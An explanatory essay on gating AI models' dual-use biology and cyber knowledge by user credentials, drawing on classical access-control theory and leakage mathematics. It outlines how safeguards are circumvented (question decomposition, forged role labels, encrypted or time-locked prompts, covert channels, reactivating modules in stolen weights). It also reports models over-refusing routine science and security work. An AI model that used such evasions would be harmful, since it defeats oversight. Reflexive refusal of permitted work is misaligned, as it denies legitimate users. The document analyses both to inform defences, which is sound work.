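# Credential-Conditioned Access to Dual-Use Knowledge in AI Models

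## Why the same question may deserve different answers

Under credential-conditioned access, an AI system gives or withholds certain answers according to checkable evidence about the person asking. It applies mostly to dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends, such as how pathogens evade immunity or how attackers exploit software flaws. The legitimate and harmful uses can overlap closely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 AI model, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Because of this overlap, developers now sort users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the launch page of a later model with strong biology and hacking skills, describes access for vetted organizations.

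*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher asks because a vaccine has to present these features to the immune system, while someone planning harm may ask because a virus without them could escape immune detection. This is a grey-zone request, meaning its harmfulness depends on who asks and why, not on its wording.

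### The two errors

Under a rule that depends only on the text, a model must treat the attacker and the vaccine researcher alike. It can either answer both, which helps a malicious user (under-refusal), or refuse both, which denies help to a legitimate one (over-refusal). Wybitul calls this forced choice the dual-use dilemma. Reading the sentence more carefully cannot resolve it, because the sentence contains no further information. Better resistance to jailbreaks, the inputs that make a model give what its safeguards are meant to withhold, does not resolve it either, because the attacker here doesn't need one.

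Let *p* be the share of malicious people among those who send the question, *H* the harm from answering one of them, and *B* the benefit from answering one legitimate user. Answering everyone causes an average harm of *pH* per request, and refusing everyone forgoes an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. No rule based only on the text can do better than the smaller of these two losses, even if it chooses at random which requests to answer, so a credential would have to reduce the loss below that level.

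Suppose that a share *a* of legitimate users hold a credential, and that a share *b* of malicious users do too. The loss from answering only credential holders is *bpH* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*B*. Checking credentials is better than refusing everyone when *a*(1 − *p*)*B* exceeds *bpH*. It is better than answering everyone only if the harm prevented, (1 − *b*)*pH*, exceeds the benefit lost to legitimate users without a credential, (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)*B*.

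Wybitul draws the same distinction in words. Where systems already refuse, he argues, verification can be a strict improvement, because legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing. That is true for users, but it holds for safety only while *b* stays very small, and *H* in biology may be enormous. Where systems now answer, he accepts that verification is a burden and tries to bound it. In a dataset of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, about 0.85% matched his keywords for the biology of pathogens, so even a crude rule requiring verification for every match would leave most conversations unaffected. The burden would fall unevenly, though, since a working virologist would face the check constantly.

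Under-refusal also does more damage than a single answer would on its own, because an attacker can split a forbidden question into permitted ones and combine the answers, a technique called decomposition. A system that refuses to explain how to alter a virus to avoid immune detection may still answer a series of questions like the one about surface proteins.

Current systems often refuse legitimate requests and comply with hazardous ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task concerned molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom research requires. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein that could be recognized as toxic only from the attached sequence file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal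 rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the routine tasks more often, partly because the hazardous tasks deliberately avoided alarming words while the routine ones were full of them. The correlation of 0.91 between the two rates is more informative. Systems that caught more hazards also blocked more ordinary science, as one would expect if they were reacting to vocabulary with differing sensitivity.

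Many of these blocks come from a safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads requests or outputs and stops those in restricted categories. Its operators can block fewer legitimate requests if they accept missing more harmful ones, or the reverse. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of the questions in a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of the cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in its own tests, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. When Anthropic strengthened a cybersecurity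 classifier, it similarly accepted more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

### From a claim to a credential

The simplest remedy, letting users explain themselves, can increase refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them overall, but 21.8% when a student mentioned being on the defending team or having permission, against 11.6% without such a statement. Removing the statement from the same tasks lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models dated from 2024, so the exact figures are old, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) still described high refusal rates among defenders. There is some reason to distrust such statements, because attackers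 also claim to be authorized.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, conclude that a refusal policy should disregard stated purpose. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, collecting password files from cloud storage and then erasing the logs. The models refused one request and carried out the other because their preambles differed. The researchers propose rating a request's technical substance instead, including how much of an attack it would complete, how bad that attack could be and how much defenders would gain.

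This is a good argument against trusting what users say about themselves, but a weaker one against trusting evidence of who they are. Linder and colleagues themselves suggest wider permissions for users who pass stronger identity checks. Some requests remain ambiguous after any amount of technical analysis. Writing an exploit, for example, is routine in a commissioned security test but can be criminal elsewhere. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says the difference depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization.

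A locked medicine cabinet on a hospital ward shows how a system can establish those facts. A nurse holds a badge to the reader and types a PIN. This step is authentication, which establishes who the user is. The *Glossary* published by NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as proving possession and control of something bound to an account. The cabinet's software then checks whether nurses on this ward may take morphine. This second step is authorization, which decides what an authenticated user may obtain. A porter's badge can pass authentication and still not open the drawer, and neither check establishes what a nurse will do with the morphine. The badge is the credential, meaning checkable evidence of who someone is or what they may do. For an AI service, the credential might be a verified account, a certificate or a digitally signed token.

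### Where a credential can act

Once a server has checked a credential, the AI system has to change its behavior accordingly. Computer security has formal models for the access decision itself, but language models add a problem because their knowledge is not stored in separate parts. Designers can intervene at four places, which differ in how much restricted knowledge (knowledge that only authorized users should be able to draw out) remains in the model that everyone else uses.

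**Text in the model's input.** The server can put a role label or secret key before the user's question, and the developer can train the model to give restricted answers only when the label or key is present. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) takes a similar approach, with permission labels for the user's query, the available tools and any outside documents. The model still contains the restricted knowledge when an unauthorized user queries it, and only its learned behaviour keeps it from sharing that knowledge. *No More, No Less* (2026) points out that putting less information in the prompt doesn't remove any knowledge from the model. Whether the learned behaviour is dependable has to be tested. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) studies it with database queries, where a program can verify exactly what each role may see.

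Developers can try to concentrate restricted knowledge in a module of the network that the server switches off for unauthorized users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) did this for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language during training. With the module off, the model still contains any restricted knowledge that ended up in the shared parts of the network, along with anything a reader could infer from neighbouring subjects. The amount varies by subject. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no clean way to separate harmful and useful abilities that overlap heavily.

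**Routing to a different model.** The server can send authorized users to one model and everyone else to another. In the strictest version, the second model is trained without the restricted material, so it can provide only what can be inferred from the rest of its training data. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a gold standard, but each additional set of permissions requires another training run, which is very expensive for the largest models. Companies use a cheaper version. As of August 2026, Anthropic sent flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, a less capable model. Opus 5 still has all the biology knowledge from its own training, though less than Fable 5, and the protection depends on a classifier flagging the request.

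A credential can change **the setting of a classifier outside the model**, loosening or removing the filter while leaving the model unchanged. Anthropic did this in 2025 for users its staff had vetted by hand, and again in June 2026 with Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. The model that unauthorized users reach still contains all the restricted knowledge, so one request that the classifier misses can be enough to reveal it.

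Refusals that training has built into a model remain when the outer filter is lifted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from the company's program for security professionals. On a set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its outer safeguards on and 2.0% with them off. A version that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less completed 95.0%. For these requests, a credential that only switched off the filter gave its holder almost no additional help, and the holder needed access to a different model.

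### Three adversaries

A safeguard can be strong against one opponent and useless against another, so any claim that access control works has to name the opponent.

The first is a user without a credential, who can reach the model only through the provider's service but can send any text, try jailbreaks, open several accounts and split a question into parts across many conversations. A user with a low access tier is in much the same position when seeking answers reserved for a higher one. Security engineers call a successful attempt privilege escalation. Protection against both kinds of user depends heavily on where the credential acts. If the module holding the restricted knowledge is missing, a jailbreak can recover little, but a trained refusal or a classifier has to stop every attempt because the knowledge is still in the model.

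A credentialed user can misuse access without a jailbreak. The user's laboratory and biosafety certificate may be genuine even when the purpose is harmful, and a thief with a stolen login looks the same to the server. All four mechanisms will deliver the restricted answer in these cases because they are designed to deliver it to credential holders. The remaining safeguards are to grant narrow permissions, monitor their use and revoke them quickly. OpenAI, for instance, adds monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations to its identity checks.

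The third adversary has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer may have published them, or someone may have stolen them. A credential check is a separate program on the provider's server that runs before or around the model. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machine without that program, because no calculation inside the network depends on it. They can type the label themselves if the check relied on a label in the input, or leave out the classifier if it relied on one. A module that the server only switched off is still in the file, and Roland and colleagues found that raising its contribution from zero to one restored the ability to the level of an ordinary model.

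A developer's only reliable protection against this adversary is to leave the knowledge out of the file. Roland and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the dual-use modules before publishing a model's weights. To test whether the knowledge would come back, they retrained their reduced models on 512 passages from each removed subject, roughly half a million tokens (word fragments). The reduced models resisted relearning about as well as models that had never seen the material, and much better than finished models trained to forget it. But half a million tokens is little data, and Roland and colleagues expect that anyone with substantially more data or computing power could train part of the ability into a model, even one that never had it.

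## What formal access-control models require

Deleting restricted knowledge from a model also withholds it from virologists who should have it. Restricting information to certain users is an old problem in computing. Early computers ran one person's job at a time, so operators could run classified work separately. By the mid-1960s several people could use one machine at once, and only its software kept their data apart. Researchers then developed formal models of who may access which information and how a system should enforce those rules. Most of these models assume that information sits in separate containers such as files, and a language model has no such containers.

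### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes access with a table. Each row stands for a user or program, and each column for an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what that user or program may do with the object, such as reading or writing to it.

For a language model, the columns would be categories of knowledge. The permissions below are invented, but the three biology categories come from Wybitul's paper. CRISPR is a method of editing genes, and a penetration tester attacks computer systems on behalf of their owners. Everyone except the developer has proved their identity to the provider.

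| | Basic biology | CRISPR protocols | Viral surface proteins | Exploit writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | answer | answer | refuse | refuse |
| Certified virologist | answer | answer | answer | refuse |
| Penetration tester | answer | answer | refuse | answer |
| Ordinary developer | answer | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Suppose the student and the virologist both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The system finds "refuse" in the student's row and "answer" in the virologist's, so it can treat the same question differently depending on who asks. But the system must first determine that the question belongs in the third column. An operating system can find the right column for a file because a program has to name the file it wants to open, whereas a question to a language model doesn't name the column it belongs in.

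The objects, which form the columns of the matrix, are also hard to define. Lampson called the choice of objects a matter of convention, which designers settle to suit each system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) assumes that information divides into "mutually exclusive partitions" and compares each partition to a vault of diamonds, where anyone with the combination can take any diamond. Knowledge of viral surface proteins doesn't divide this way, because it applies to vaccine design, diagnostic testing and immune escape. Narrower categories help, but a single sentence can still apply to all three.

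The system must also find the right row of the access matrix. In Lampson's design, the system itself attaches the sender's identity to every message. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. A server can similarly put a role label before a user's question. But the model receives the label and the question as one stream of text, and a user can type a second label. The server guarantees that the first label is genuine, but the model will ignore the second only if it has been trained to. Looking up the permission outside the model avoids this problem.

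A provider can store the table by column, as a list of approved users for each category, or by row, as a set of permissions that each user holds. Lampson calls a permission held by the user a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket. A digitally signed token is a modern example. A provider can withdraw access at once by deleting a name from its own list, but a token it has already issued keeps working until it expires, unless the server checks for cancelled tokens.

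### Roles and attributes

A provider with millions of users can't write a row for each. Role-based access control instead assigns permissions to roles and roles to users. During a session, a user activates only the roles needed for the work at hand. A virologist preparing an undergraduate lecture could activate a "lecturer" role, and the system would refuse the surface-protein question until the virologist switched to the "certified virologist" role. This limits the damage from mistakes and, if switching requires a fresh login, from a thief who takes over the session, but it doesn't really restrain the virologist, who can switch roles.

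Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, write this as a formula for language models. Let *S*(*r*′) be the set of queries assigned to role *r*′, and let *r*′ ≤ *r* mean that role *r* inherits the permissions of *r*′. The queries open to role *r* are then

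*A*(*r*) = the union of *S*(*r*′) over all roles *r*′ ≤ *r*.

The model answers queries in *A*(*r*) normally and refuses all others with probability 1. In the organizations that Almheiri and colleagues simulated, the chief executive inherited every permission. This may suit business records but is a poor rule for pathogens. The director of a virology institute may no longer work with viruses but would still inherit every permission the staff hold.

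Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed role with a rule that the system evaluates at each request, using facts about the user, the object and the circumstances. Saltzer and Schroeder give an early example, a file that users may open only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. For the surface-protein question, the rule might be:

allow if the certificate is valid today AND it covers this category AND a biosafety committee has approved the user's current project.

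This model comes closest of the classical models to what grey-zone requests require, because its rules can refer to purpose. But the system can only use a stated purpose if someone other than the user, such as the committee, has vouched for it.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

Permissions are useless if a program can get around them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the threat from a malicious user with permission to write programs on a shared machine. Most machines limited which parts of memory a user's program could reach, but lifted those limits for the operating system. Operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, and a mistake in any one instruction could give the malicious user control.

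Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, devices or other programs, the monitor checks whether the user it is running for has permission. The monitor must run at every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test thoroughly. If it meets these conditions, the system's security no longer depends on all the other code being correct.

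For the virologist's question, part of the monitor looks up the virologist's permissions in a database. This part is a short piece of ordinary code and can plausibly meet all three conditions. The other part has to recognize that the question or the answer concerns viral surface proteins. A safeguard classifier can do this for every request, on a server that users cannot alter. But the classifier is a neural network, and nobody can show that it will recognize every possible phrasing, either by inspecting its learned numbers or by testing all the phrasings. An attacker can therefore get past it without tampering, by finding a wording that it misclassifies.

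Almheiri and colleagues trained models to decide from a role and a question whether to grant access, in simulated organizations with 20 roles, and measured how often the models were wrong. On questions adapted from a public dataset, the two best small classifiers granted 18% to 19% of the requests they should have denied and denied about 5% of those they should have granted. Language models trained to write either an answer or a refusal granted 24% to 34% of the requests they should have denied.

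These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so current ones may do much better. Some errors were also avoidable, because the tests included nonexistent roles and garbled role names, such as "one.two" for "1.2", that an ordinary database lookup would reject. Still, a lower error rate would not satisfy Anderson's requirement that people be able to establish that the monitor is correct.

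Because nobody knows how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles to follow. The best known is least privilege, which says every user and program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The virologist would get access to one category for the length of one project, rather than indefinite access to everything about pathogens. *No More, No Less*, from the previous section, applies the principle inside the network by limiting which computations a request can use.

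Three of the other principles are harder for AI services to follow:

- **Fail-safe defaults.** Access should depend on explicit permission, with refusal as the default. A mistake in a list of permissions locks out a legitimate user, who will complain. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone in, and perhaps nobody notices. AI services mostly use prohibitions, answering whatever the classifier doesn't flag, because a general assistant that refused every unlisted subject would be of little use.
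- **Complete mediation.** The system should check every access, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If a provider revokes the virologist's access on Tuesday, Monday's answers may still be in the conversation, where the model can draw on them on Wednesday.
- **Least common mechanism.** Users should share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share is a potential path for information between them. A single network that has learned from all the data and serves every user is close to the opposite.

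### Bell and LaPadula's two rules

A monitor can control who reads a file, but the reader may then copy its contents somewhere less protected. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a mathematical model of security that later addressed such copying as well. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates it in simpler notation. Every object has a classification, and every subject (a user, or a program acting for one) has a clearance and a current level no higher than that clearance. Some levels rank above others, as Secret ranks above Confidential. Others are separate compartments, so clearance for virology gives no access to hacking techniques.

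The simple security property forbids reading above one's clearance:

if *u* can read *n*, then clearance(*u*) ≥ classification(*n*).

The \*-property, pronounced "star-property", applies to subjects that the designers do not trust. It forbids them to write below their current level or read above it:

if *u* can write to *n*, then classification(*n*) ≥ current level(*u*);

if *u* can read *n*, then current level(*u*) ≥ classification(*n*).

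Together, the two parts of the \*-property let such a subject write only to objects classified at least as highly as anything it can read at that moment. A malicious program therefore cannot read a secret file and copy it into a public one.

In the running example, the student lacks the clearance for viral surface proteins and gets a refusal, while the virologist gets an answer. The \*-property then stops the virologist's software from saving that answer in a file the student can open, but it does not stop the virologist from retyping the answer in an email or explaining it in person. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same work, describes subjects as surrogates for users, and the rule applies only to the surrogate. Lampson's matrix has the same limit. Its copy flag controls whether a user may pass on a permission, so even if the virologist cannot give the student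 access, the virologist can still share the answer.

Saltzer and Schroeder call control over information after its release "putting strings on information". Their example is the Top Secret label on a military document, which works because the penalties for disclosing the document are severe. A provider can put similar conditions in a contract, but an answer carries no label once someone pastes it elsewhere.

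The rules can also treat the language model itself as a subject that has read all its training data. If some of that data is highly classified, the model's current level must be high, and the \*-property forbids it to write anything for the general public, even a recipe. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system called ADEPT that worked this way, giving every output file the highest classification found among its inputs. Under ADEPT's rule, a chatbot trained on such data would be useless to almost everyone.

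Bell let trusted subjects ignore the \*-property, but only after someone had demonstrated that those subjects would not commit the violations it prevents. A public language model that contains restricted knowledge needs this exemption. Its developer can report test results, but these fall well short of the demonstration Bell required.

Information can also escape while every subject obeys both rules. Rushby describes a malicious program that reads a secret and encodes it by opening some public files and leaving others closed, using each file as one bit. The program then gives up its access to the secret, lowers its level, checks which files it has open and writes the secret in a public file. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, notes that such hidden routes, called covert channels, are beyond the scope of these access controls. Refusals could create a covert channel in a language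 model. If a filter blocked only correct statements about a restricted subject, a user could have the model repeat several candidate answers and see which one was blocked.

A proof that a system obeys its rules is not evidence that the rules keep information secret. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every step preserves security. As Rushby recounts, the computer scientist John McLean reversed the \*-property so that information could flow only from higher levels to lower ones, and proved essentially the same theorem.

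### Noninterference

Another approach defines security by what an unauthorized user can observe. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer named this property noninterference in 1982. In Rushby's summary, the actions of highly cleared users must have no effect on what less cleared users later see. Let *α* be the full sequence of actions on a system, and let purge(*α*, *u*) be the same sequence without the actions of anyone whose information user *u* may not receive. For every sequence *α* and every command *c* that *u* might give,

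output(*α*, *u*, *c*) = output(purge(*α*, *u*), *u*, *c*).

This definition rules out the trick with the open files, because what the public user reads would depend on actions that the purge removes.

In a language model, the secret enters through the training data. Let *M* be the model trained on all the data, and let *M*₀ be a model trained in the same way without the restricted data. Noninterference then requires that, for every unauthorized user *u* and every conversation *x*,

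*d*( *M*(· | *x*, *u*), *M*₀(· | *x*) ) ≤ *ε*.

Here *M*(· | *x*, *u*) gives the probability of each possible answer to that user, and *ε* is a small number. The distance *d* can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of answers. Suppose *M*₀, which contains only general biology knowledge, would answer the student's surface-protein question correctly 5% of the time. If *ε* is 0.01, *M* may give the student a correct answer at most 6% of the time. The condition does not limit *M*'s answers to the virologist.

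This is a much stricter standard than a low rate of successful jailbreaks, since it covers every conversation a user could have. It also has complications that a computer with files does not:

- Small differences add up. Over *k* separate answers, the limit can grow to *kε*, so an *ε* of 0.01 guarantees nothing after 100 answers.
- An outright refusal violates the condition, because *M*₀ would have attempted an answer and probably got it wrong. The refusal may reveal only that the subject is restricted. Evaluators could allow for this by putting the same refusal filter in front of both models.
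- Two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, so some distance between *M* and *M*₀ has nothing to do with the restricted data.
- Someone has to decide which documents count as restricted, and an ordinary virology textbook may contain much of the same information.

The cost of training *M*₀ also limits such comparisons to smaller models, like those of Roland and colleagues.

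### The inference problem

Even when *ε* is zero, an unauthorized user can get anything that *M*₀ could infer from permitted data. Database designers call this the inference problem, in which users can deduce a restricted answer from permitted ones. Saltzer and Schroeder note that when a system releases statistics about a file but no individual entries, users may still be able to deduce the entries.

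Suppose a payroll database reports only averages. The average salary of all ten employees is $50,000, and the average of the nine who are not the director is $45,000. The director therefore earns 10 × $50,000 − 9 × $45,000 = $95,000, although no query returned that salary. The database could detect this by checking whether the two groups differ by a single person. A language model has no list of records to compare, so it is much harder to tell when the answers to a student's permitted questions about basic biology together reveal a restricted answer. This is the problem behind decomposition. The model can also combine the answers itself, whereas the payroll user had to do the arithmetic.

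Dual-use facts may be harmless separately but dangerous in combination, and security labels don't solve this problem. In the lattice models that Sandhu reviews, combined information takes the lowest label that is at least as high as the label of every part, so combining two public facts always produces public information.

### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul proposes an access-control system for language models that would refuse grey-zone requests unless the user has the right verification. The provider and outside experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into **content categories** by field and risk. Existing risk lists, such as the biosafety levels for laboratories, mostly cover whole organisms or compounds. Experts would have to split these entries into narrower topics, for instance separating how people obtain a pathogen from how they grow or purify it, and judge how often each topic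 is used for harm.

Wybitul cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists the ingredients of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a piece of knowledge, unlike a chemical ingredient, has no clear boundaries. He accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that legitimate work needs.

Each category then gets a **verification mechanism**. In his biology example, basic knowledge needs none, CRISPR protocols need an identity check, and viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. They don't establish a user's competence or purpose, so they mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. A biosafety certificate is stronger evidence, but it concerns the safe handling of organisms. A computational biologist who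 designs vaccines and never enters a high-security laboratory might not have one.

The system would next perform **output classification**, assigning the model's answer to a category as the model writes it. Wybitul describes three ways to do this and says that nobody has validated any of them for sorting knowledge by risk:

- The provider could route users to separately trained models, which he considers robust but impractical because it might require dozens of them.
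- One model could have a small expert module for each restricted category. When the model began to use its virology module, an outside program would check the user's permission and stop the answer if necessary. Someone who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge inside it.
- A separate classifier could read the outputs. This is the easiest option to deploy, but providers often use a classifier weaker than the main model to avoid delays, and attackers can exploit the gap.

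The system's response would depend on the category's risk and the classifier's confidence. If the match was clear, the system would refuse and name the verification the user needs. If the match was doubtful, the model could finish its answer while the system logged more detail and reviewed the text before releasing it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions. If the student asked about surface proteins, the system would explain that a certificate is required, but it would give the certified virologist the answer.

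The framework satisfies the requirements that concern the user's identity. Permissions come from the provider's records, so users cannot gain a role just by claiming it. The lookup is simple enough to verify, and the check applies to every output. The framework's categories also support least privilege better than a single "trusted user" status would, although a certificate gives its holder access to a whole category for every project. An attribute-based rule could narrow that access.

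The framework does less well on fail-safe defaults. The system refuses by default only after it has recognized an answer as restricted, and it releases any restricted answer it fails to recognize. The most important decision, whether an answer is restricted, therefore depends on a learned component that cannot meet Anderson's standard of verification.

Wybitul argues that decomposition becomes much harder because an attacker would need real credentials to ask grey-zone questions. This holds for the parts that experts have placed in restricted categories. But the system judges each output separately, and he gives no rule for permitted outputs that become dangerous when combined. The system also cannot control what the virologist does with an answer. Logs may help investigators afterwards, but they also link named people to sensitive questions, which Wybitul acknowledges as a surveillance risk.

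How close the framework could come to noninterference depends on how much restricted knowledge remains in the model the student uses. Separate models would therefore come closest, and an output classifier would be the furthest from it.

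## What can be proved about leakage and secret keys

Mathematical results show limits on what any output classifier can guarantee, however well its developers train it. Other results apply to models that give restricted answers only when the input contains a secret key.

### Why filtering by meaning has limits

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filters that check the text itself, for example against a list of banned words, from filters that check its meaning. Safeguard classifiers check meaning, and they can't catch everything, for two mathematical reasons.

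Whether a computer program is harmful depends on what it does when someone runs it, and Rice's theorem, a classic result about computation, shows that no procedure can decide this correctly for every possible program. The theorem matters less in practice, because it concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory and a filter could still judge most of the programs that people actually request.

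The other reason is that a user can ask the model to encrypt its answer by a rule the user can reverse. The output may then look like gibberish, or even like an innocent sentence, but it carries the same information. Any innocent text could be a forbidden text encrypted by some rule, so a filter that receives only the output, and cannot tell which rules the user knows, would have to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any such rule accurately, which is more realistic for models that can run code. It does not cover filters that also read the prompt, where the instruction to encrypt may be visible.

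But a prompt can hide its instructions too. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using a time-lock puzzle, a scrambled message that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to read. A user puts a forbidden request in the puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, while a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If the user and the model share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time cannot distinguish them. The proofs use specially constructed models, which Ball and colleagues accept may be contrived, so the results don't show that any commercial model has this weakness. They do rule out a general guarantee for filters that use much less computation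 than the model, as safeguard classifiers often do.

Decomposition needs no encryption. In one of Glukhov and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an email and two short programs in three separate conversations. Each has ordinary uses, but together they make a tool for spying on what someone types. A filter that judges one output at a time cannot stop this, because the forbidden combination never passes through it. In the extreme case, two permitted outputs are enough. The user assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other, then asks the model for a forbidden text in binary, one digit at a time.

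The attacker does need to know how the pieces fit together. For example, assembling a forbidden text from single letters requires already knowing the text. Decomposition is therefore most useful to someone who has a plan but lacks some of the parts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem, and they adapt Bell and LaPadula's security levels to systems in which language models use tools.

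### Measuring leakage as a change in belief

If permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, counting forbidden outputs is a poor measure of safety. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) instead measure what the adversary can infer. The adversary uses a second language model to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, send these to the protected model and combine the answers. On questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, this attack extracted more information than a well-known jailbreak method.

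Let *p*₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before the conversation, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

*p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The logarithm measures how much the belief grew, and multiplying by *p*₁ gives less weight to growth that still leaves the adversary unsure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first gives a leakage of 0.03 and the second 2.85.

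Suppose a forbidden question has eight possible answers, A to H, which seem equally likely to the adversary. The correct answer is F. The adversary asks three permitted questions, and each reply rules out half of the remaining candidates.

| Replies received | Candidates left | Belief in F | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 3 |

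Each of these three replies leaks only 0.25 to someone who has seen none of the others. Together they leak 3, four times the sum of the separate amounts, because a reply leaks more to someone who already has the others. A filter that keeps no record across conversations would rate all three as equally minor.

Two replies can together reveal a forbidden answer even if neither leaks anything about it alone. Suppose the answer is the last digit of the sum of two random digits, and each reply reveals one of those digits. Learning one digit leaves all ten possible answers equally likely, so the leakage is zero. Learning both determines the answer, which is a leakage of 3.3 bits.

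Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no single reply can leak more than *ε* to any adversary, then *k* replies leak at most *kε*, plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. The limit on a single reply must hold even for adversaries who already know a good deal. In the example with eight candidates, someone who has narrowed them to two gains 1 from the next reply, so *ε* is 1 and the limit for three replies is 3. In the example with two digits, the extra term accounts for the leakage, because anyone who knows the final digit can work out either number from the other.

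A related formula gives the smallest number of questions an adversary needs. Suppose the secret is one of *K* equally likely possibilities and each reply reveals *I* bits about it on average. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, show that an adversary who accepts a probability *δ* of being wrong needs at least

((1 − *δ*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

questions. With 1,024 possibilities and a 10% chance of error, this comes to 8 questions if each reply reveals one bit, and 80 if each reveals a tenth of a bit. A provider might use the formula to limit how many questions a user can ask, but would first have to estimate *I*, and someone with ten accounts gets ten times the limit. The formula also assumes that replies are independent of one another once the secret is given, which the example with two digits violates.

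### What a limit on leakage costs

A provider could enforce a leakage limit by refusing at random. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns the model's reply with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise, where *t* is the leakage allowed per question, *ε*, divided by the most that a single reply could leak. Suppose a reply can leak at most 1 and the provider will tolerate a total of 0.5 over ten independent questions. Then *ε* is 0.05, and the system answers 5% of the time. Legitimate users who go through this mechanism get 5% of the usefulness they would get without it.

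No provider would run a service like that, but more sophisticated mechanisms are also limited. Glukhov and colleagues express the dual-use dilemma mathematically by proving that a legitimate user can learn at most *ε* plus two other amounts. The first depends on how much the user's question differs from the closest forbidden question, and the second on how far the reply strengthens belief in permitted answers. The first amount is zero for a virologist who asks the grey-zone question itself.

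The proof assumes that the same mechanism serves everyone, which is no longer true when access depends on credentials. The provider can hold anonymous users to a small *ε* and lift the limit for a certified virologist, but this still restricts legitimate users who have no credential. The limit on total leakage also still applies to the anonymous service, and *k* has to include every question an attacker can ask through any number of accounts.

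### Combining two models so that neither reveals its secrets

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) proposes a way to bound leakage without refusal, for organizations that want to train a model on internal documents that only some employees may read. The organization divides the documents into two sets so that no secret appears in both, and trains one model on each. To write a reply, the system compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and keeps roughly the smaller. A token becomes unlikely if only one model gives it a high probability, so the system rarely reveals a secret from either set.

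Segal and colleagues define token exposure to measure how much one model reveals compared with another. A token's relative probability is its probability divided by the geometric mean of all the token probabilities in the same model. Its exposure is its relative probability in one model divided by its relative probability in the other.

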